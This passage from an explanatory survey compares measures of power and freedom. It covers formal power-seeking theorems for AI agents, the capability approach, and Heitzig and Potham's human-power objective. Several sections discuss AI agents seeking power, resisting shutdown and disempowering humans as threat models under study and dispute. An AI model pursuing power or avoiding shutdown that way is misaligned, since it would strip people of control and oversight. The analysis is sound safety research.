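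Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, gives enough weight to the future, and finds itself where it can't reach any state it saw in training. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the numbers of states and actions are finite. Their most doubtful assumption is that training selects at random among the goals consistent with the training rewards. If training favours simple goals, or goals like those people write about, 90% of the possible goals could have much less than 90% of the probability.

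### Ranking positions without a number

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about goals and does not reduce power to a single score. He describes an agent's position as a decision tree, which branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways.

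To test whether agents would seek power in each sense, he imagines one that maximises expected utility but has random goals. The distribution of goals must treat all outcomes alike and include every pattern of preferences except complete indifference. The table shows what such an agent does when choosing between two positions.

| Relation | The first position has more power if | The agent's choice |
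|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second does, and more | More likely to be the first |
| Interiority | it extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to be the first |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to be the first |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to be the first |

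Interiority therefore gives the strongest support to *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means. Permuted inclusion gives the weakest, because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway. Interiority is also the hardest relation to satisfy. In the four-outcome example, inclusion ranks the AI above the person, since the AI can produce C and D as well as A, B and any mixture of the two. Interiority doesn't rank them, because someone who wants A most can already get it for certain and would gain nothing by changing places with the AI. If the AI had buttons only for C and D, the two would be unranked under inclusion and equal under permuted inclusion.

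Many positions remain unranked under all four relations. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable if the ranking is to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For the case of four outcomes, his proof compares a veto with a boost. The veto lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets an agent raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it with the veto, but has a 5/6 chance of avoiding it with the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the veto and a 1/2 chance with the boost. So which position has more power depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

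With independent, uniform rewards, POWER is exactly 0.6 for both positions. A slight change in the reward distribution would be enough to put either one ahead. POWER always gives a result, but in cases like this the modeller's assumption about rewards determines it. Someone measuring a power gap could run the calculation under several distributions and count neither side as ahead if the lead switches between them.

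The rankings are more useful for extreme levels of power. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent of the kind he considers would prefer a different position. If future AI systems have a good chance of approaching absolute power, most of them would be tempted to seek it, unless they could already expect to do very well without it or the attempt had serious downsides. If they live in a crowded world where every gain in power closes off something else, the theorems support much weaker predictions.

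### Thorstad's objections

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that such theorems are poor evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, even though money would help with many of his goals, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power so far that people permanently lose theirs. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is mostly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

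Thorstad also objects to treating all reward functions alike when developers will choose among them. A later version, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), develops this into an argument against shuffling rewards among options. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make this person a mugger, but that doesn't mean they are lucky not to be one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more shuffles that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

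Thorstad's Dreamland objection replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that if we accept this result, the danger has an easy fix. If we instead reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then the number of states also provides little evidence about whether agents would avoid shutdown.

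The 2024 paper also argues that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. As evidence that real systems understand more, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a moral objection when asked, but it is weak evidence about what an agent does in the middle of a long task.

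Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though this may be hard. Tarsney, replying to the earlier version, agrees that the existing theorems rely on special assumptions and offers his own as a more general replacement. He uses the random draw of goals to represent our ignorance, not to predict that real systems will have random goals. He thinks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a fair point about risk, but it depends on how ignorant we are about the goals that training produces, and we can't determine that from theorems about shuffled rewards.

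Most of these objections don't undermine POWER as a measure of ability. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek POWER to save the whales. That is a serious gap if POWER is used to forecast catastrophe, but a measure of ability should give the same score to a benevolent agent and a malicious one in the same position. Knowing how much a whale-saving system could do with other goals is useful, for example because someone might steal it and give it new ones. For this purpose, the rewards in the average are a range of test goals, and the measure doesn't assume that the agent is likely to have them.

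Dreamland is different because it distorts POWER as well. If an agent can move freely among nine sheep-counting states or stay in any of them, and each state has an independent reward, its POWER approaches 9/10 as γ approaches 1. This is higher than the 4/5 for the AI that controls all four outcomes. Giving the nine states a common reward lowers the score to 1/2, but doing so requires a judgment about which differences matter.

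### Several agents at once

So far, each agent has acted alone. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents will disempower others. Tarsney gives an extreme case in which no one's power reduces anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that each would go along with whatever anyone else proposed. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings, given how the others would behave.

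*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos's 2021 work under Turner's mentorship, extended the measure to games with several players. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports the main result, which is that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Roughly, this means the players cannot all have a lot of it. For games where everyone receives the same payoff, there was only a partial result in the opposite direction.

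Most real situations lie between these extremes. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) ran experiments on some of them, using reinforcement learning agents in simple environments. They found that, on average, the agents tended to compete over states that were useful for reaching their final goals, even when those goals did not conflict. Harris and Suo limit this finding to the settings they examined.

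The four-outcome example shows how much another agent's goals can affect a person's POWER. Suppose both parties press a button and the AI's choice always determines the outcome. If the AI's rewards have nothing to do with the person's, the person gets an average outcome and has a POWER of 1/2. If the AI wants the opposite of what the person wants, it picks the worst of the four outcomes for them, and their POWER is 1/5. If it wants exactly what the person wants, their POWER is 4/5, higher than the 2/3 they had when their own buttons worked.

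## The capability approach and the measurement of freedom

Economists and philosophers were asking how many real options people have, and what those options are worth, long before anyone defined POWER. They wanted to compare people, often to decide who needed help. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) gave this work its central idea. Economists who later tried to measure freedom of choice developed formulas close to those for empowerment and POWER.

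### Why neither money nor satisfaction is enough

Utilitarians compare people by how satisfied they are. Sen objected that satisfaction depends on temperament and expectations as well as circumstances. A disabled person may be naturally cheerful or have learned to hope for little. A measure of satisfaction would then show nothing wrong, even if the person couldn't leave the house.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing *primary goods* instead, which are things that help with almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Sen replied that such goods are means rather than ends, as *Freer than others* explains in the London Review of Books. People can do different things with the same goods because their health, body size and climate differ. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) retells Sen's example of two people with equal incomes, one of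 whom needs a wheelchair and therefore needs more money to live as well as the other.

Sen therefore looked at what people are able to do and be. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in a strike. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, illustrate the difference with two people who are not eating, one fasting and the other starving. Their functionings are alike, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to eat.

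A person's *capability set* contains every combination of functionings they could achieve. Combinations matter because achieving one thing can rule out another. Suppose a woman can work in her village and spend her evenings with friends, or take a better job in town and get home too late to see anyone. If a bicycle lets her get home early enough, her capability set gains the combination of the better job and evenings with friends.

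Whether the bicycle helps depends on *conversion factors*, the conditions that determine how far a person can turn a resource into a real opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* divides them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions. The woman has to be physically able to ride, her neighbours have to tolerate women on bicycles, and the road has to be passable. Ratti and Graves point out that a bicycle is very useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but may be useless in a desert. If any of these conditions fails, owning the bicycle does not expand what the woman can do. The remedy might be an adapted bicycle, a change in local attitudes or a better road, depending on which condition failed.

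London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express this as a formula:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

Here *x* stands for the person's resources, *s* for the conditions of their society, *c* for their personal characteristics, and *f* for how they use the resources. The result, *b*, is a combination of functionings. The person can choose *x* and *f* from the options available to them, but they cannot change *s* or *c* in the short run. Their capability set, *Q*, contains every *b* they can reach.

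The formula leaves open which functionings matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers with a list of ten central capabilities: life, health, physical safety, the use of one's mind, emotional attachments, the ability to plan one's own life, relations with other people, relations with animals and nature, play, and some control over one's surroundings. As Ingrid Robeyns explains, Nussbaum argues that all governments should guarantee their citizens a minimum level of each. Having more of one does not make up for having too little of another. The list deliberately leaves out real opportunities that do not help people flourish. Ratti and Graves give the example of being able to become a hitman. They also note that it is unclear where Nussbaum's minimums lie.

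Sen has refused to fix a list of capabilities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he asks whether the idea of human rights requires a complete list. He accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose, but he thinks people should decide which capabilities matter through public discussion, rather than have theorists settle the question permanently. This makes measurement harder, because a fixed list lets statisticians compare countries and decades. However, a fixed list may leave out something that becomes important later, such as internet access.

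### Counting options

Even a complete description of someone's capability set doesn't show how much freedom it offers. Economists usually study this problem with a simpler object, a *menu* of options from which a person picks one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus that meets three conditions:

- *No choice:* all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
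- *Some choice:* a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank.

They proved that only one ranking meets all three, and it simply counts the options.

The four-outcome example shows why menus are ranked by size. By the no-choice condition, {A} offers as much freedom as {C}. Independence allows B to be added to both without changing this, so {A, B} is equal to {B, C}. Likewise, {B} is equal to {D}, and adding C to both makes {B, C} equal to {C, D}. So {A, B} and {C, D} offer the same freedom, although they share no options. The same steps show that any two menus of equal size offer equal freedom. Larger menus rank higher because adding a second option to a menu of one increases freedom, and independence extends this gain to longer menus.

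Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the conditions to see which one makes rankings depend only on the number of options. If a second option need not add freedom but must not reduce it, a ranking that treats all menus as equal also becomes possible. If adding an option to both menus may also turn a difference into a tie, a ranking can count options only up to some limit. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options, and Foster concludes that the no-choice condition is the main reason. That condition implies that someone whose only option is prison is as free as someone whose only option is a job they love. Foster finds this acceptable only if we know nothing about the quality of the options.

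Independence causes a different problem because near-identical options count in full. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only in a red car. Neither has any choice, so they are equally free. If both gain the use of a blue car, independence requires them to remain equally free. But the first can now choose between rail and road, while the second can choose only the colour of the car. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing the range that the options cover instead of their number. A second car would then add little, but someone has to decide how far apart any two options are.

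### Options for someone who may change their mind

If we know exactly what a person wants, we can value a menu by its best option. The other options then seem worthless, since the person will never choose them. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, she is as well off when engineering is the only career open to her as when she can choose from many.

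Foster describes how the economist David Kreps gave the unchosen options a value in 1979, by supposing that people do not yet know what they will want. Extra options are then useful in the way that insurance is. In 1995 Kenneth Arrow turned this idea into a measure of freedom. For a menu *M*, it is

*U*(*M*) = *p*₁ · max *u*₁ + *p*₂ · max *u*₂ + …

Each *u* is a utility function the person might turn out to have, and *p* is its probability. The maximum is the highest utility that *u* assigns to any option on the menu.

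Foster illustrates this with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who wants to see dancing on some nights and fighting on others. The table shows how much she values each of three films.

| Film | Dance night | Fight night |
|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −3 | 3 |

If the two moods are equally likely, each film alone has an average value of 0. A menu of W and Z scores 4, because Kamala gets 5 on dance nights and 3 on fight nights. Adding Y leaves the score at 4, since she would never choose it. Arrow's measure thus gives a higher score for variety only when the person might have a use for it.

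This depends on Kamala knowing her mood when she chooses. If she had to buy her ticket in advance, either W or Z could turn out badly, and Y would be a safe choice. Sen proposed a stricter ranking for such cases, in which a menu ranks at least as high as another only if it has a single option that is at least as good as everything on the other menu in every mood.

Arrow's measure also needs probabilities and utilities that can be added together, while Foster's own ranking, *effective freedom*, needs neither. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might have. A menu of W and Z ranks above a menu of Y alone, but W alone and Z alone can't be ranked against each other, because each is better in one mood. If only one preference is possible, this ranking compares menus by their best option. If every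 preference is possible, a menu ranks above another only if it contains everything on the other and more. Tarsney's relation of inclusion applies this idea to lotteries.

Foster can also turn effective freedom into a number by counting both the options on a menu and those the menu makes unnecessary. The menu of W and Z scores 3 because Kamala would never miss Y, so Y counts too. Between the two extremes, the score depends on which preferences the modeller considers possible, which is a judgment about people that no theorem about menus can replace.

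### When outcomes depend on other people

Treating a person's options as a menu assumes that they get whatever they pick. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, describes a man who relaxes by walking in a forest. A new law allows his neighbours to hunt there. He can still go for a walk, but he might be shot, so the same action no longer guarantees the same outcome. Bervoets proposes ranking societies either by the best outcome a person could reach if everyone else cooperated or by the best they can guarantee whatever others do.

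Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, measures the freedom of a role in society, such as bus passenger, by the mutual information between the strategies that people in the role actually choose and the outcomes they get. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in each situation. The score is high if people choose many different strategies and each reliably leads to its own outcome. It is low if they all choose the same strategy, or if chance or other people determine their outcomes.

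His main example is a simplified model of the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. A passenger can walk or try to take the bus, and the driver can stop or drive past. Once a black passenger is on board, the driver may tell her to give up her seat to a white passenger. She can give it up, or refuse and face arrest. On 1 December 1955 Rosa Parks refused, and the police arrested her.

Rommeswinkel argues that a list of options misdescribes this situation. Every black passenger had the option of refusing to give up a seat, but only a few women were brave enough to take it. In his account, the law did not require anyone to give up a seat, so a list of legal options would leave out what drivers did. A list of all possible actions would include building one's own vehicle. Using observed behaviour instead avoids both problems.

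A made-up example of people already on the bus shows how the measure works. Half the passengers are black. One in a hundred of them refuses to stand, and the police arrest everyone who refuses. One in ten white passengers gives up a seat voluntarily. Rommeswinkel's formula gives the role of passenger about 0.13 bits of freedom. Separate calculations would give black passengers 0.08 bits and white passengers 0.47, an average of 0.27. The combined figure is lower because race, which nobody chooses, helps determine who has to stand. If no black passenger refused and no white passenger stood, race alone would determine who stood, and the score would be zero.

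The example also shows a weakness of the measure, which does not account for how good the outcomes are. When refusals are rare, the score rises as more black passengers refuse, even though each of them goes to jail. Rommeswinkel puts the value of outcomes in a separate term, which a policy maker has to supply.

The policy maker also decides which outcomes count as different, and this decision can determine which policy gives people the most freedom. Rommeswinkel models an economy in which people differ in their tastes and productivity and the government chooses how progressive its income tax is. If only differences in consumption count, a flat tax gives people the most freedom. If only differences in labour count, a progressive tax can give them more, if productivity varies enough between people. If both count, the tax's progressivity does not affect their freedom.

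### The overlap with empowerment and POWER

Counting options is the freedom measure closest to empowerment. When each action has a deterministic result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. The logarithm rises with the number, so empowerment and counting rank positions identically. Pattanaik and Xu's three conditions for ranking by counting are therefore also conditions for ranking by empowerment in the deterministic case, and the objections to counting apply to empowerment too. Someone whose only option is prison and someone whose only option is a job they love both have zero bits of empowerment, and gaining a second car increases a person's empowerment as much as gaining access to a train.

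POWER has the same form as Arrow's measure. Arrow averages the value of the best option on a menu over the utility functions a person might have, while Turner and colleagues average the value of the best policy available from the current state over the reward functions an agent might have. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from the next step onwards, multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ. Both measures assume that the person or agent knows the utility or reward function before acting.

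In the four-outcome example, suppose that every preference order over A, B, C and D is equally likely, and that the favourite is worth 4, the next best 3, and so on. The average value of the best option is then 2.5 on a menu of one, 3⅓ on a menu of two and 4 on the full menu. Dividing these averages by 5 gives 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, which are exactly the POWER scores for one, two and four outcomes with independent, uniform rewards.

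Foster shows that this version of Arrow's measure ranks menus in the same order as counting. So if outcomes are certain and permanent and the modeller treats them all alike, counting, empowerment and POWER all rank who has more power in the same order and differ only in the size of the gap. The order can differ only if something breaks the symmetry, such as faulty buttons or rewards that favour one outcome.

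Rommeswinkel's measure uses the same quantity as empowerment, the mutual information between what an agent does and what happens next. Empowerment takes the maximum over every mix of actions, whereas Rommeswinkel uses the mix that people actually choose, so his score can never exceed the maximum for the same strategies and outcomes. He also proves that if people control their outcomes perfectly and reach each one equally often, his measure equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes. The effective empowerment of Myers, Ellis and colleagues, which applies to AI assistants, also replaces the maximum with the actual mix, but it is calculated from actions and later states instead of complete strategies and chosen categories of outcome.

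The table applies these measures to the four-outcome example.

| Measure of freedom | Person | AI | Closest measure from AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 4 | Empowerment (1 and 2 bits) |
| Arrow's measure, with the values above | 3⅓ | 4 | POWER (2/3 and 4/5) |
| Rommeswinkel's measure | 0 to 1 bit | 0 to 2 bits | Effective empowerment (same ranges) |

In the Montgomery bus example, the result depends heavily on whether we measure possible or actual behaviour. A black passenger who was told to stand could bring about two outcomes, standing or arrest. A white passenger could also bring about two, standing or sitting. Measured by possible behaviour, each therefore had 1 bit of empowerment. Measured by actual behaviour, the made-up figures give black passengers 0.08 bits and white passengers 0.47. But if white passengers were all content to stay seated, they would score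 zero, lower than the black passengers they displaced. This is because mutual information alone cannot distinguish people who always comply out of fear from people who always stay seated because they are comfortable.

A modeller can make this distinction with POWER by assigning low rewards to arrest, but Sen's approach is more useful for deciding which rewards are reasonable.

### Conversion factors, reasons and minimums

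Conversion factors do affect empowerment and POWER. If the woman with the bicycle can't ride it, her probability of reaching town in the model will be low, which lowers both scores. But these probabilities combine her health, her neighbours' attitudes and the state of the road. A low score doesn't show which is the problem, whereas London and Heidari's formula represents them separately. They stress that it is always an ethical question whether to give people more resources, improve their personal abilities or reform their society.

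Ratti and Graves audit AI systems by asking which conversion factors the designers assume users have, and how the design takes account of them. A widely used American algorithm for predicting health risks shows why these assumptions matter. It used people's past spending on care to estimate how much they needed. Spending is a reasonable guide for people who can get care, but those without insurance or a nearby clinic may be very ill and spend little. The algorithm rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

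They also imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select recipients from health records. The designers might assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which would exclude people without secure housing. They might also discard badly scanned records because they take more work to process, which would exclude patients from poorer areas.

Ratti and Graves propose an audit in which developers document each design decision and software flags passages relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then review the results and discuss changes with the developers. The audit could reveal why an AI system fails to help some people, but it doesn't produce a score, so it can't show whether a power gap is widening.

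In the capability approach, it also matters whether people have reason to value an option. London and Heidari distinguish between weak and meaningful benefits from AI. A smart speaker that plays music on command lets its owner do something new, but this makes no real difference to many people's lives, so the benefit is weak. A benefit is meaningful if it improves someone's basic capabilities or advances their considered plan of life. For instance, an AI model that builds web pages from plain instructions could help a small business owner who can't afford a programmer. Both systems add new outcomes, so both would raise empowerment, and the speaker might raise it more because it can play so many songs.

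London and Heidari keep a person's values separate instead of combining them into a single number. One life may be better than another for someone's career but worse for their family, in which case neither ranks higher. A life counts as one of the best available if no other available life is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so several lives can qualify. POWER, by contrast, requires each reward function to put all outcomes on one scale.

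The third distinctive element is a minimum that gains elsewhere cannot offset, an idea that poverty indices also use. London and Heidari set a minimum for each basic capability, with Nussbaum's ten as their example, and write *Q*\* for the part of the capability set that meets all these minimums. They require that an AI system not leave a person with an empty *Q*\*. The person must also still be able to reach a life at least as good, by their own values, as each of the best lives available to them before.

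Suppose an AI system gives someone access to a thousand new films but cuts off their only access to a doctor. Counting options and measuring empowerment would both probably show a gain in freedom. POWER could rise or fall, depending on the rewards. If every life still open to the person falls below the minimum for health, *Q*\* is empty, and London and Heidari would call the change a serious moral wrong regardless of the films.

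London and Heidari's model has limits as a measure of the power gap. It covers only the human side, because its agents are people and an AI system appears as a resource or as something that changes their situation. London and Heidari also intend the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and they warn against using it to automate checks on AI systems.

The minimum can also offer little protection. It requires only that *Q*\* contain at least one combination, so an AI system could satisfy it while leaving someone exactly one decent life. The rule about best available lives would usually forbid this, but it depends on what the person values now, and London and Heidari treat those values as fixed. If someone has learned to hope for little, a system could remove many of their options without breaking either rule. Sen raised the same problem with using satisfaction to measure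 well-being.

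## A goal-attainment measure built for AI systems

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, designed their measure as an objective for AI systems. It assesses how well a person could attain each of many goals, whether or not the person has those goals, so it does not rely on the person's present values. Heitzig and Potham took the idea of real opportunity from Sen but did not use a list of valuable functionings. Such a list is hard to compile, and an AI system would need a deep understanding of human life to apply it.

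In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose most of their formulas based on the behaviour those formulas would encourage in an AI. Their second version, published in August 2026, derives similar formulas from axioms.

### Attaining one goal

A goal is again a set of states. If each state includes a record of what led to it, a goal can also be about the course of events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of eating an apple after finishing the coffee. The *goal family* is the list of goals over which the measure is computed. In the August version, it must have *coverage*, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal.

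For each goal *g*, the AI estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. The estimate is 1 if the goal is already attained, and 0 if events have ended without it. In any other state *s*, it is

*C*(*s*, *g*) = γ · E[*C*(*s′*, *g*)].

E is the average over the possible next states *s′*, weighted by their probabilities, which depend on what the person, other people and the AI do. The discount rate γ reflects that a goal can lose its relevance while the person waits. If γ is 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to attain in ten steps scores about 0.90.

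These probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. In a simple version, the person is more likely to choose an action the better it serves the goal, and a number β sets the strength of this tendency. If one of two buttons is certain to work and the other is certain to fail, the person presses the working one with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). This probability is 1/2 when β is 0 and approaches 1 as β grows. An error rate of one in five corresponds to a β of about 1.39.

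The 2025 version adds habits, social norms and beliefs about what other people will do. It also assumes that the person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham included this assumption to give the AI a reason to make promises, and they say it is not meant to be realistic. The assumption is sensible for an objective, but it could make the measure describe people's power less accurately.

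### From goals to bits

The second step combines the scores for all the goals into *individual power*:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*, *g*)^ζ.

The sum is over the whole goal family, and ζ is a number greater than 1, usually 2. Someone who can choose with certainty among *k* separate goals has log₂ *k* bits.

In the four-outcome example, let the goals be A, B, C and D, with no discounting and ζ = 2. The person can be sure of attaining either A or B but has no chance of C or D, so the sum is 1² + 1² + 0² + 0² = 2, which gives 1 bit. The AI can be sure of attaining any of the four, so its sum is 4, which gives 2 bits. So far the results are the same as for empowerment.

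Whether the buttons or the person goes wrong one time in five, the chance of success is 0.8 for both A and B. The sum in each case is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, or about 0.36 bits, whereas empowerment was 0.28 bits with faulty buttons and 1 bit with a person who errs.

The person who makes mistakes has the same working buttons as before but gets less real opportunity from them. In Sen's terms, how reliably someone chooses is a personal conversion factor, and individual power accounts for it through the model of behaviour. An AI system would therefore lower people's scores by confusing them into pressing the wrong button and raise them by labelling the buttons clearly.

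The score alone can't show which kind of problem a person has. But the calculation uses separate models of the person and the world, so an analyst can repeat it with a model of a person who never errs. A rise from 0.36 bits to 1 means the problem is in the person's choices, while an unchanged result means it is in the buttons.

### The axioms behind the formula

The axioms for the first step require, among other things, that the score depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events and be below 1 for any goal not yet attained. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

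The axioms for combining goals are more restrictive. Four of them require that

- relabelling the goals changes nothing;
- a better chance of attaining any goal always increases power;
- a goal with the same chance in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher;
- adding a goal that the person can't reach makes no difference.

Together these imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal, and that an unreachable goal contributes zero.

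The next axiom favours reliability by requiring power to increase when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This means ζ must exceed 1. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, one deciding between A and B and the other between C and D, so that each of the four goals is attainable with probability 1/2. If ζ were 1, the sum would be 2, the same as for someone who can choose A or B with certainty. With ζ = 2, the sum for the coin tosses is 1, or 0 bits, so the person with two certain options has more power.

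Another axiom requires two situations to keep their order when a delay to every goal shrinks all the chances by the same factor. Together with the earlier axioms, this leaves only terms of the form *C*^ζ, apart from a constant multiplier.

The logarithm follows from the last axiom, that power in two unrelated parts of life must add up. Someone who can choose between two meals and among four films has eight possible combinations. Their power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the sum of 1 bit for the meals and 2 for the films. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", so deriving it from an axiom is an improvement in the second version.

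No axiom fixes ζ at 2, but Heitzig and Potham argue for that value by symmetry. A person who can choose any of four outcomes has 2 bits. If one outcome occurs whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If a fair lottery picks the outcome, the sum is 4 × (1/4)^ζ, which is 1/4, or −2 bits, when ζ is 2. In Heitzig and Potham's view, the person has all the power in the first case and nature has all of it in the lottery, so the two scores should be equally far from zero.

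This argument is fairly weak. The person has no influence over a lottery or a fixed outcome, and POWER scores both 1/2. The argument also depends on negative scores, which coverage normally prevents.

The size of the power gap depends on the choice of ζ. The person who errs one time in five has about 0.52 bits when ζ is 1.5, 0.36 when it is 2 and 0.03 when it is 3. An AI that never errs has 2 bits in every case. Raising ζ from 1.5 to 3 therefore widens the gap from about 1.5 bits to almost 2, although neither side's situation has changed.

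### Combining people, moments and possible futures

An AI that affects many people needs some way to weigh their power. Yang and colleagues found that assistants serving one person often disempowered a bystander, and a plain sum of scores would count this as progress whenever the first person gained more bits than the bystander lost. Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives more weight to people with little power:

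*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*).

The sum is over people, and each person adds an amount of disempowerment. The positive number ξ determines how strongly the formula penalises inequality. If ξ is 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2 and someone with 2 bits adds 1/4. A person with unlimited power would add nothing.

Suppose two people each have 1 bit, so the sum is 1. If one of them loses that bit, their contribution rises to 1, and the other person's contribution stays above zero however much that other person gains. The loss of someone's last binary choice therefore outweighs any gain to the other person. In general, if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, gains to *k* other people who have 1 bit each cannot make up for this loss.

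With ξ = 1, the value chosen in 2025, the guarantee covers gains to only one other person. If two others each go from two certain options to five, their combined gains outweigh the loss. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33. One person with 1 bit would then add as much disempowerment as 8.6 billion people with 2 bits each, so the least powerful people would determine almost the whole score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

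The same kind of formula combines power at different moments, with a discount for later ones and a number η that penalises unevenness. With η = 1 and no discount, two moments at 1 bit each add 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the sum, whereas one at 0 bits and one at 2 add 1 + 1/4 = 1¼. A smaller sum means more power, so steady power is better. A third number, ρ, penalises uncertainty in the same way. When ρ is 1, an even chance of 0 or 2 bits is worth about 0.68 bits, less than a guaranteed 1 bit. The final result is *long-term aggregate human power*.

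The measure combines people's power at each moment before combining across time, so it doesn't track who has the least power. It gives the same score whether one person is always powerless or everyone takes turns being powerless. Heitzig and Potham also give an alternative that calculates each person's lifetime power first and then combines people. With ξ above 1, this version gives taking turns a higher score. They prefer the first order partly because it gives a figure for humanity's power at each moment.

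In both versions, adding a person lowers the score, because everyone with finite power adds some disempowerment. With ξ = 1, the aggregate is 0 bits for two people with 1 bit each, but 1 bit for one such person alone. Adding moments has the same effect. The formula is therefore reliable only for comparing futures with the same people and the same length. Otherwise, an AI could raise the score by reducing the population. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics, and with deciding who counts as human, when the measure is used on a very large scale.

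### What an AI pursuing this objective would do

The AI in Heitzig and Potham's proposal chooses its actions at random, with better odds for those that score higher, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. At one setting, an action that scores a bit higher is twice as likely. They expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power, and fully maximising it could damage those. But they point out in the 2025 version that random choice is also dangerous, because an AI with access to a switch that destroys the world would have some chance of flipping it.

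They prove several results about small, simplified situations. In one of them, the AI decides how many options to offer a person who makes mistakes. Every option leads to a different goal, and the model treats all the wrong options as equally tempting. The number of options that gives the person the most power is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

A person who picks the wrong one of two buttons one time in five has e^β = 4, so when ζ = 2 the best menu has three options.

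| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 80% | 0.36 bits |
| 3 | 67% | 0.42 bits |
| 4 | 57% | 0.39 bits |
| 9 | 33% | 0 bits |

With nine options, the person has no more power than with one. An AI maximising empowerment would keep adding options, because mistakes don't affect the empowerment score. The result also depends on ζ being above 1, because adding options would always help if ζ were exactly 1.

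In the second result, the AI asks a person to confirm an order once before acting. The person wants it to do task A or task B, and gives the wrong order one time in ten. With γ = 0.99, the discounted chance of getting the intended task is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once. If it asks for confirmation once, and starts over when the answers differ, it does the wrong task only when the person errs twice in a row, and the discounted chance rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because of the delay.

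The 2025 version gave a result of two confirmations for the same error rate and discount, because it did not discount the first round of questions. The prediction that the AI will check before acting is therefore more reliable than the exact number of confirmations. Both calculations assume that the AI cares only about the person's present power. If it also cared about later power, it would have a reason to ask more often, since the person keeps the choice for as long as the AI waits.

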